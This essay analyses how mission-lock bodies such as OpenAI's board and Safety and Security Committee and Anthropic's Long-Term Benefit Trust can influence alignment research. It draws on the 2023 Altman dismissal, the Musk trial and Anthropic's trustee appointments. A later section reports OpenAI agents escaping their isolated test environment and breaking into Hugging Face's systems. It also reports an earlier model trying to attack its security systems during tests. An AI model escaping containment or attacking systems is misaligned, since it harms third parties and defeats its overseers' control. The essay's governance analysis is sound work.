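The board also lost its allies inside the company. Sutskever and Murati had supplied much of its evidence about Altman. Sutskever's absence, by some accounts, worsened the Superalignment team's shortage of compute, and Murati left in 2024. The executives who stayed had seen how the attempt to remove Altman ended, so a later board would probably find it harder to persuade anyone to collect screenshots as evidence about a CEO.

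### Why the staff signed

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to cheer Altman's removal, or to feel strongly about it either way. They did feel strongly, partly because of money. Foley & Lardner argues that the share sale could have made employees considerably wealthier, so they were unlikely to support anything that disrupted it. Microsoft was also discussing how to compensate those who left. Heath reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in texts with Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares.

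Some people signed for reasons that had little to do with money or Altman's merits. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms. Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides. CTech reported that he felt the company would be destroyed if he did not, and the Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reported that he called the move a "Hail Mary".

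These accounts describe a coordination problem. An employee who thought the board was right still had reason to sign if she expected most of her colleagues to leave, because staying would have meant working at a nearly empty lab that depended on Microsoft for its computing. Each signature made a mass departure look more likely, which gave the next person more reason to sign. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many employees trusted Altman, and two of the people who signed had compiled the evidence against him.

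The same process could have helped the board if a few respected research leaders had defended the decision on the first day. Doubtful employees might then have expected enough people to stay. Campbell's reasoning suggests that some of the staff who cared most about safety would have been open to this if they had believed the company could survive.

### What the investigators and the jury decided

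Taylor and Summers oversaw the new board's review of the dismissal and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, OpenAI (2023) announced in December. The firm reported in March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, completing an inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

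WilmerHale's findings do not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. A board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to, so the firm did not conclude that they had been wrong. Taylor said the firm had found that the directors acted in good faith amid a breakdown of trust, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

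McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. She testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director and that, as she recalled, Taylor brought up his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers.

According to Good Morning America, WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected Altman's dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Later boards know that dismissing a chief executive can bring a company close to collapse, and the episode therefore doesn't show that a board with that knowledge would go ahead.

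On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors in Musk's case took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Their verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest. It was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

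The testimony remains the best evidence available, though every important witness had something at stake. Murati now runs her own AI company, and Toner and McCauley were defending the decision that led to the loss of their board seats. Sutskever, by contrast, had financial reasons to favor OpenAI. He held about $7 billion of its equity at the time of the trial, and he had said in his deposition that the company was probably paying his legal fees. He still confirmed under oath what he had written about Altman, which makes that part of his evidence more credible.

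### Whether the directors had other options

With four of the six votes, the directors had legal options besides the one in Mowshowitz's essay. They could have added members, taken away Altman's board seat or ordered an investigation. It is less clear whether any of these would have worked.

The board had been trying for months to expand, and had considered four AI safety experts, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over such appointments and generally preferred people with commercial startup backgrounds. Once Sutskever joined the three outside directors, they had enough votes to break the deadlock. Adding two allies would have given the outside directors five of eight votes without Sutskever, so they would have kept a majority even if they later lost his support.

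The directors' defenders reply that Altman would have fought such appointments while still running the company, and there is some evidence for this. In April 2023 he suggested that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. Toner testified that the conflict did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. The majority was also fragile, and a few weeks of pressure might have split it. Sutskever considered an article Toner published that October close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that he had at one point supported her removal.

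If the board had removed Altman as a director but kept him as chief executive, he would have lost his vote but still controlled much of what the directors heard about the company, and he could have kept trying to change the board's membership. Brockman's resignation is only weak evidence of how a leader might react to losing his seat, because he was protesting against Altman's dismissal.

The directors could also have listed in writing what they expected Altman to tell them, set a deadline and warned him that they would fire him if he failed. No witness describes them doing this. Milder attempts had already disappointed them. In April 2023, Altman told Toner that he would talk to D'Angelo about how D'Angelo communicated with staff. She later learned that he had never tried to solve the problem and had only complained that one of Quora's products used Anthropic's models. Murati's written complaints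 of 2022 included proposed remedies, and a year later she was giving Sutskever evidence against Altman. But neither woman's request came with a threat from the board to fire him.

Conditions about honesty are also hard to enforce. Directors learn that a chief executive has hidden something only when another source reveals it, so a chief executive who hides things well will appear to comply.

An independent investigation would have dealt with that problem, and the case against it is the weakest. WilmerHale investigated from December 2023 to March 2024 while Altman ran the company, and the company stayed together. The old directors could have hired lawyers to secure records and interview the people Sutskever had named. Sutskever feared that Altman would make the matter disappear if he heard of it, and an investigation by a board that Altman distrusted might have provoked a confrontation anyway.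 But employees would have had much less reason to threaten to resign over an investigation than over a dismissal, and the directors would have had findings to show them by the end.

Most of these objections rest on the directors' belief that they could no longer trust what Altman told them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Directors who trusted their chief executive's figures but disagreed with him about compute would be in a better position, because they could set a deadline for more chips and use his reports to check whether he had met it.

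### Structure or execution

The crisis has two competing explanations. One is that the staff's equity and an outside buyer made the dismissal unworkable, however well the board handled it. The other is that the directors failed because they gave no proper explanation, prepared little and had no successor who would defend their decision.

OpenAI's employees could threaten to move almost the whole business to its largest investor over a weekend, which employees of most companies cannot do, because Microsoft had money, chips and a licence. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft had rights to all the intellectual property OpenAI developed during their agreement, short of artificial general intelligence. The staff could probably have continued much of the same work at Microsoft.

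How people who knew the board's reasons acted also supports the structural reading. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, and she still put her name first on the letter. Sutskever had written down many of the reasons himself. If the two best-informed executives would not stand by the board, a fuller public statement might not have kept the rest of the staff on its side.

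Murati's part in the crisis also supports the execution reading. Toner testified that Murati told the directors she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have done this, but said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors had appointed a successor before they knew whether she would stand by them, and two days later they had to find another.

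Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The executives' ultimatum would have let the directors stay if they explained themselves, and employees complained in their letter about how the board had dismissed Altman. According to Foley & Lardner, any advice the board took seems to have been cursory, and it had no clear plan for communicating with staff and investors, which left Altman's side to tell the story. The directors also acted while the share sale was pending. Waiting until employees had sold their shares could have removed one of their strongest reasons to revolt.

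But better preparation would have been risky. The directors would have had to consult Microsoft, sound out research leaders and get a firm commitment from a successor, and any of these people might have warned Altman. The four directors would then have lost their majority if he had won over just one of them. So the poor execution was partly a result of the board's weak position.

The execution reading best explains why the revolt spread so fast and met so little resistance, while the structural reading explains why the directors had to give in once it had spread, even though they still held a legal majority. A single case can't show whether a well-prepared board would have kept enough of the staff to survive.

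By May 2026 OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. If employees still held the same proportion of the company as in 2023, buying out their equity would cost an outsider roughly $250 billion to $290 billion. Employees would now lose more if a dismissal damaged the company, but they would find it much harder to get another company to compensate them.

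## Whether choosing the right people can do the work of a budget

The strongest reply to the argument is that, if dismissing a chief executive is so dangerous, a mission-lock body can try to choose one it will never want to dismiss. A chief executive who shares the mission will make thousands of decisions about compute and staff much as the trustees would have, including many they never hear about. The trustees could then shape the whole research portfolio through a single appointment, without any power over the budget.

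Trustees who can't rank 300 projects themselves can still look for a chief executive who would rank them well. That person can also respond to events that weren't foreseen when a budget was set. For example, a chief executive who cared about alignment research could have increased the amount OpenAI promised in its 20 percent commitment as the company grew, without being asked.

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests how much choosing the right chief executive might be worth. In the earlier example, the chief executive's favourite projects were worth 0.6 times as much to the board as its own favourites, and the board got about 56 percent of the value it could have had. If the board appoints someone for whom that fraction is 0.9, it gets 82 percent. If it keeps the old chief executive and informs itself on four times as many decisions, it gets only 63 percent.

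Choosing successors well would also strengthen the threat of dismissal. If a board could raise a successor's chance of restoring the missing compute from 50% to 90%, the shortfall it tolerates would fall from 15 points to about 8 in the base case.

### Telling candidates apart

Anyone who wants to run a frontier lab will say that safety matters, so trustees need evidence that is harder to fake, such as how a candidate divided an earlier budget. Even that can mislead, because a candidate who raised spending on alignment research may have funded the kind that also improves products.

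Suppose the share of compute that candidates would give alignment research is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If trustees judge five candidates perfectly and pick the most generous, that candidate would give 15.8 percent on average. If the trustees' assessments correlate only 0.5 with what candidates would actually do, the average falls to 12.9 percent. Doubling the field to ten without improving those assessments raises it to only 13.8 percent, so in this example trustees gain more from better judgment than from a larger field.

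The result therefore depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic says its board chose the first five after a year-long search for people with thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist interviewed by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing them could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. For research, good character is not enough, because an honest and careful trustee may still be unable to tell a promising alignment programme from a weak one.

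### Who is available

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Few people could run a company of that size and keep the respect of its scientists, and even fewer would slow the business down for research not aimed at a product.

More candidates are available for seats on a board or trust, which are part-time. OpenAI's directors were considering four AI safety experts in 2023. But people who understand alignment research often work at a lab or own shares in one, and Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. Conflicts of interest can also arise after someone is appointed. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had put on Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026, presumably for that reason, according to loops. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, has since joined the board of the foundation that controls Anthropic's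 main competitor.

### Pressure after the appointment

A chief executive can neglect long-term research without becoming greedy. In 2023 Anthropic argued that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. A chief executive who sincerely believes this may prioritize the next product every quarter for the sake of the mission.

Anthropic makes a similar case in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document reviewed by lawyers, so it is a poor guide to what the chief executive would do in a crisis. But this one does show how easily concern for safety and concern for market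 position can lead to the same budget.

The trustees are also exposed to pressure. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and stepped down in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he oversaw it. But the rule against financial stakes applies to serving trustees, and a trustee who hoped for an executive job afterwards would have a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who might offer it.

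### From the chief executive to the heads of research

The mission-lock body does not appoint the people who rank the projects. A chief executive who wants more long-horizon research has to find a head of research who agrees, from among the few scientists the staff would follow. Even then, the chief executive does not control much of the detail. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, set its own new priorities in December 2026.

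A preference can weaken with each appointment. Suppose an ordinary lab would give alignment research 10 percent of its compute, and the trustees want 20. Suppose also that each appointee's preferred share is only 70 percent as far above 10 percent as that of the person who chose them. The directors then want 17 percent, the chief executive 14.9 and the head of research 13.4, so about a third of the extra 10 points the trustees wanted remains.

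The seven-tenths figure is invented, and the true value could be above one, since trustees with no technical training might appoint a director who cares about alignment research more than they do. Ilya Sutskever's value to OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that individuals near the bottom of the chain matter a great deal, though no overseer had put him there to protect the team.

### Whom Anthropic's Trust has chosen

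Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best available test of whether choosing the right people can substitute for controlling the budget, but only a partial one, because it has never had to find a chief executive. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, already had the job when the first trustees took office. OpenAI provides little more evidence, since its board's last attempt to choose a chief executive, in November 2023, led to two interim appointments in three days.

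The Trust has chosen directors whose experience is mostly in running large organisations. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix and is now the board's lead independent director. Vas Narasimhan, a physician, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Anthropic did not say that the Trust had picked Liddell, but loops infers it by elimination. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

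Neither Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, nor Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, mentioned views on alignment research as a qualification when explaining these choices. Amodei said that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries, and that Anthropic thinks every day about getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale". She praised Liddell's record of helping organisations get technology and governance right when the stakes are high. Shah said the Trust's task is to appoint directors who will balance the company's mission with its commitments to stockholders.

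Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the Trust's directors a majority of the board for the first time, but they lost it when Kreps left the next month. His seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. During those five months, Anthropic prepared its share sale and the founders' new voting rights. The trustees may have been searching carefully, but their power to appoint a director has no effect on the board while the seat is vacant.

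The Trust was also short of members, with only three of its five places filled from late January until July. The economist Ben Bernanke then joined, Cuéllar left, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs took one of the two vacant places in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Shah is the only original trustee who remains.

| Main background | First trustees, 2023 | Trustees in late October 2026 |
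|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl | Neil "Buddy" Shah |
| Security and public policy | Jason Matheny | Richard Fontaine |
| Alignment research | Paul Christiano | None |
| Effective altruism organisations | Zach Robinson | None |
| Economics | None | Ben Bernanke |
| Physics | None | Christopher Stubbs |
| Vacant | None | One place |

The trustees' freedom to choose directors is also limited. 凤凰网 reports that the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for one designated seat of its four and then put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The same applies if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. If the company's leaders and staff opposed the Trust, it could therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats. loops also notes that the Trust appears to be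 party to a voting agreement, unpublished as of early October, which might bind it to appoint directors in certain ways.

### Good governance and AI safety

Mowshowitz writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The table supports this view. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, yet none of the four in office that October had come from alignment research. Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models, was closer to the subject than most of them, but he had gone to work for Anthropic.

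Anthropic's case for the newer trustees is that AI will affect far more than technology. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) pointed to AI's consequences for global health, international security and society. Shah said the Trust needed people who understood competition between nations, and that it appointed Fontaine for his national security experience. Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Stubbs is a scientist who worked on the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". He had also helped Harvard staff get access to AI models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

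The trustees may have to deal with a government that wants control of a model, or with executives who hide an accident, and a former central banker could be more useful then than a specialist in neural networks. Narasimhan's experience is even relevant to research portfolios. Drug companies pay for projects that take a decade and usually fail, so he may have more practice than any other director at protecting long-term work from the demands of the next product. But he can't judge from that experience which alignment projects should get the chips.

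The chief executive has spent his career in the field. The Trust's directors can ask him whether he has considered the alternatives and notice if his answers change, but they are unlikely to overrule him on the science. He therefore keeps what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over decisions.

Dario Amodei may already share the mission, in which case the trustees have no need to correct him. But then Anthropic's research portfolio reflects the judgement of founders who chose themselves, and it would look much the same if the Trust did not exist. However good the company's alignment research is, it is not evidence that choosing people works for a mission-lock body until that body has chosen someone who changed the research.

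### Two chief executives who both value safety

Suppose the Trust's directors do have to choose a CEO, and two candidates, Rivera and Lund, pass every test of character. Both turned down better-paid work for the sake of safety. Both promise alignment research a fifth of the compute and will keep that promise.

Rivera expects AI systems more capable than people within two years. She would spend most of the fifth on monitoring models, testing them and training them to report their own mistakes, because research that takes ten years would come too late. Lund thinks these methods will fail once models are clever enough to get round them, so he would spend most of the fifth on understanding how neural networks work and on theory that might still hold for much stronger systems. A third candidate, Hart, cares less about safety and offers only 12 percent, which he would divide equally.

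| Candidate | Alignment research in total | Work expected to help within two years | Long-horizon research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera | 20 percent | 16 percent | 4 percent |
| Lund | 20 percent | 6 percent | 14 percent |
| Hart | 12 percent | 6 percent | 6 percent |

Trustees who select for commitment to safety will reject Hart but have no way to choose between the other two. If they toss a coin and get Rivera, long-horizon research receives less than it would have under Hart. The trustees will have determined how much alignment research the lab does, but not what that research is about.

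The disagreement is realistic. Altman and Brockman took a position similar to Rivera's in their 2024 reply to Jan Leike, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers, whose commitment to safety is not in question, have since moved toward it.

The trustees could interview candidates about research as well as values. But they would then have to decide whether Rivera or Lund is right, which takes much of the knowledge they would need to write the budget. A shortlist also limits how many of their preferences they can satisfy. Choosing one person out of ten conveys at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, enough to settle three yes-or-no questions on which candidates are evenly split. If the trustees had seven such questions and the answers were independent, only one candidate in 128 would give the answer they wanted to every question.

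In practice, a person's opinions about research are correlated. Someone who expects very capable AI soon will probably favour monitoring over theory and quick experiments over slow ones, so the trustees can predict much of a candidate's portfolio by asking a few good questions. Selection is therefore more powerful than the count of bits suggests, but the trustees have to accept a candidate's opinions more or less as a package, including the ones they dislike.

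The trustees also shouldn't expect the package to stay the same. Suppose they appoint Lund because they want long-horizon research, and a year later new results persuade him that Rivera was right about the timing. He moves 10 percentage points of compute to monitoring. He has broken no promise, and a chief executive who ignored the evidence would be worse. If the trustees chose him for the honesty that Amodei admired in Stubbs, they could not have predicted his budget.

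### What the reply achieves

Mission-lock bodies can influence research by choosing people. A trust with a real choice of chief executive could easily double alignment research's share of compute, if the candidates differed enough and the trust could tell them apart. Even in the pessimistic calculation, where 30% of the difference is lost at each step, alignment research gets a share about a third larger than it would at an ordinary lab.

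Even with careful selection, these bodies still lack fine control. Once Lund has the job, the trustees cannot reverse his 10-point shift or keep one theory team going through a bad quarter. They can advise him or work through the directors to replace him, but replacing him brings back the problems of dismissal that careful selection was supposed to avoid.

Replacing a chief executive is least disruptive when the incumbent leaves by choice, because the directors have to appoint somebody and the staff have nobody to bring back. Anthropic's trustees will have their best opportunity to influence its research when Dario Amodei leaves. To use it, they will need a full set of directors already in place, including some who can question candidates closely about alignment research.

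## What the power to halt a model release adds

A mission-lock body may wait a decade for the chance to choose a chief executive, but a lab releases models several times a year. If the body has a release gate, it can delay or forbid a release until the company meets its conditions. It can use this power often, and each use does much less damage than dismissing the chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation has a release gate through its Safety and Security Committee, which is the best counterexample to the claim that mission-lock bodies can only hire and fire.

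### From advisory group to release gate

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Jan Leike resigned. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee at first only made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. That September Altman left, and OpenAI gave the committee an oversight role under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. The Decoder lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

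The October 2025 settlement with the attorneys general strengthened the committee's rights and required it to stay in the Foundation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can require safeguards or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds permit it. Those thresholds come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and a group of staff judges whether a model has crossed one. Without the committee's power to override the thresholds, managers could have argued that a model was ready because it met rules they had written themselves.

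Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general define those issues to include all actions and decisions of the committee's members. A member who also sits on the company's board therefore cannot count lost revenue as a reason to release a model.

The committee also has a contractual right to approve company actions that relate to safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Part of the committee's scope apparently depends on another unpublished document, from September 2024. On a broad reading, the safeguards it can demand might include research. It could then forbid OpenAI from training its next model until an alignment team had a certain amount of compute, which would be close to having power over the budget. On a narrow reading, it can only set conditions for particular models, as all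 its known interventions have done.

### What the committee has done

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said its requests for information before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony from the transcript and adds that, by Kolter's account, nobody at the company pushed back.

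This is real influence, and the delays caused by questions may matter more than the formal ones. The committee can hold a model for a week, then for another, so it can increase the penalty gradually, unlike dismissal. In the earlier example, the board tolerated a shortfall of 15 points. If the board lost only 2 units by delaying a release, and the delay had the same even chance of correcting the shortfall, it would tolerate only 2 points. A delay also reduces what the chief executive gains by moving chips from alignment to a product, because the product comes out later.

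Nobody is known to have halted a model release to win chips for unrelated research. A committee that did so with a safe model would be stretching its authority, since a safeguard presumably has to address something the model might do.

The testimony also leaves out which models the committee delayed, how long the delays lasted, and what OpenAI changed as a result. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority or that the committee has asked for little. Two short delays in about twenty months would not show how the company would react to a six-month delay.

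Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and that other teams were doing some of the research of the disbanded Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. He may well be right, but the published testimony doesn't include how much compute that research gets. His committee can ask, but whether it can act on the answer depends on the unpublished contract.

### The July 2026 incident and the September criticisms

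OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them, then broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The committee had no release to halt, because all this happened during testing. OpenAI's employees decided how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it and when to resume after a partial repair. The committee's general oversight covers development as well as deployment, so these decisions were within its remit. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing what had happened "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Not For Private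 Gain had that report when it wrote in September, but still did not know whether the committee had played any part in the events that led to the attack.

The group also criticised the committee's capacity, since its members are part-time and have no known staff. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and Taylor indicated that it did not. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. A committee with no researchers can read the company's test results and ask for more, but it can hardly produce its own estimate of what a neglected line of research might have found.

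Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September partly addresses these criticisms, because he can question alignment researchers as a specialist. But he is another part-time member. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Kolter had still not commented publicly on the incidents by then, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA republished in Ukrainian.

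OpenAI also owes the public an annual report on its progress towards the mission. It had published none by early September, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had delayed releases, what staff and money the committee had, and how it learned of safety incidents. Not For Private Gain did not ask how OpenAI divides compute among alignment projects, so a report that fully answered its questions could still leave out long-horizon research.

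### How a gate changes what a lab works on

The best evidence on this comes from August 2026, when OpenAI applied strict safety conditions to its own research. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had critical cyber capabilities. It slowed work on the model, as its Preparedness Framework requires (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). For two weeks, the company also paused one kind of training on models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer.

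Neither of OpenAI's two main accounts of this period mentions the committee, so the episode is weak evidence about the committee's power. It does show what happens to research when a lab has to meet conditions before it can go ahead.

Much of the effort went into security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff had to isolate risky workloads from the internet and check one by one which could resume. The new monitoring also used compute. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold even after the two-week pause.

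OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first, so they probably waited less than others. It also said it was investing aggressively in alignment. But the alignment work it described in detail was for models it was already training: making them more honest about their actions, catching unsafe behaviour and stopping them from exploiting flaws in how their training scores them. This work is valuable, and a lab about to release a dangerous model should do it, but a lab with no interest in the long term would also do it to get its model released.

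Suppose a new model would bring in $200 million a week. Testing that wins the committee's approval a week sooner would then be worth $200 million to the company, which gives it a commercial incentive to fund that testing. By the same calculation, a theoretical project that no planned release depends on is worth nothing, however much it might matter in ten years.

Whether the project shrinks depends on where the extra testers come from. Suppose that 150 of OpenAI's 200 safety staff prepare releases and 50 do long-horizon research, a split invented for this example. The committee sets a condition that takes 30 more people three months to meet. If managers bring in engineers from product teams, the long-horizon group keeps all 50 people. If they take the 30 from the long-horizon group because its researchers already understand alignment, the group loses 60 percent of its staff for those three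 months. With four such releases a year, it would be short 30 people permanently.

To avoid this, a committee could ask before each release who had done the safety work and what other work they had set aside for it. Answering would take the company very little effort and would give the directors information about the research portfolio that they might otherwise never get.

### Research for later releases

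A lab that expects a strict release gate has a commercial reason to start research early. Suppose a programme has a 10 percent chance of preventing a six-month delay five years from now. At $200 million a week, the delay would cost $5.2 billion, so the programme is worth $520 million on average. If the company discounts future money by 20 percent a year, that is still about $209 million today. The gate would support long-horizon research without anyone reserving compute for it.

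Astra offers some support for this. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI calls the model's better behaviour the culmination of "several long-running alignment workstreams", from changes in early training to more careful grading later on. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. If the older research contributed to that result, it helped OpenAI justify the delayed release. But OpenAI doesn't say how long the workstreams had run, and an AI lab could call a project long-running after a year or two.

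The $209 million also overstates the incentive. Managers who think there is an even chance that the gate will be looser in five years should halve the figure. Some will expect to have left by then, and others will expect to use results published by a rival or a university, which weakens the incentive further. Research whose benefits no test can yet measure is most likely to suffer, because nobody can say which release would depend on it.

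### Requiring a research result before release

A committee could make long-horizon research a condition of release. For example, it could refuse to approve any model above a certain level of ability until researchers could reliably detect deception from a network's internal activity. The company could not earn money from releasing those models until the research succeeded, so even a chief executive who cared only about profit would want to give the research more chips.

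OpenAI came close to this in August, when it held back its largest training run until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. This was stricter than a release gate because it applied before the model existed. But OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, so it gathered whatever evidence it had within weeks. That is long enough to run tests and build new safeguards, but not to develop a new theory of how models form goals.

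A condition that took years to meet would have the same problem as dismissal. At $200 million a week, a one-year halt would cost more than $10 billion. Investors would object, staff might leave and competitors would go on releasing models. A chief executive who expected the committee to give way would have little reason to fund the research, and might look for weaker evidence that the committee would accept. The directors would also find it hard to decide which result to require, because that takes the same scientific judgement as writing a research budget.

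Christiano is better equipped than most directors to decide whether to halt a release. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) counts slowing development among the steps labs can take on their own. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Someone who holds these views could justify a costly halt, and would also have good reason to demand research that helps within three years, even if that meant less research that needs ten.

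Setting the condition well in advance would make it easier to meet. If a lab knew in 2026 what it would have to show before releasing a model with an ability it expected in 2029, researchers would have three years to work on the problem before anyone had to stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was supposed to work roughly like this, with the company updating it before any model reached a critical level of capability. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI instead designated Astra as critical before writing the safeguards for such models into the framework. A lab that drafts conditions at that stage can hardly require more than it is able to do before its next launch.

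A second document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, is weaker still. Violating it can bring penalties under California law, but it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development at the critical level. It also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases outside the company. This is a serious gap in any release gate, since a lab can benefit from a powerful model by using it for its own research without releasing it.

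### The Trust and Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy gives its Trust a right to be informed and consulted, but no power to block training or deployment. Under the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to proceed with either. If they decided to proceed, they first had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Trust. The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

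Under those terms, trustees who thought a release too dangerous could object, or urge the four directors they elect to stop it, but they could not halt it themselves. The power to halt a release therefore belonged to Anthropic's operating board, which also has authority over the research budget. A director who thought long-horizon research had too little compute could propose giving it more, without needing to hold up a model. The director could not have learned how much more the research needed from the reports that the policy required, because they dealt with the risks of particular models and the safeguards against them.

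## What control over part of the budget would require

Control over part of the budget would give a mission-lock body the direct say over research that a company's directors already have. This control could apply to money, compute or staff, but it has to cover both how much is allocated and what it is used for. A right to be consulted on research priorities covers neither, and a right to "adequate" resources for safety leaves the amount to whoever decides what is adequate.

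The power to fire a chief executive works badly against a modest shortfall in the chips given to alignment research, because the directors have to start a damaging fight to correct it. Control over part of the budget would work better only if the chips went to alignment research by default, so that a chief executive who wanted them back would have to start the fight.

### Four forms of budget power

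The strength of a power to approve the whole budget depends on what the company may spend if the trustees refuse. Suppose the trustees want alignment research to get 20 percent of compute, last year's share was 12 percent, and the chief executive wants 5. If last year's shares stay in force until both sides agree, he has to offer 12 percent but no more, because the trustees get 12 by refusing. If all spending stops instead, he can offer 5 percent, and the trustees can refuse only by shutting the company down. Approval therefore protects an existing programme better than it enlarges one, and it is as hard to use as dismissal if a refusal stops all spending.

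With a reserved share, the lab sets aside a fixed part of its compute for a programme before anyone ranks the other projects. The trustees decide only the size of the share, and the chief executive controls everything else. If the rule is well written, the programme keeps its compute even in a quarter when the trustees don't meet.

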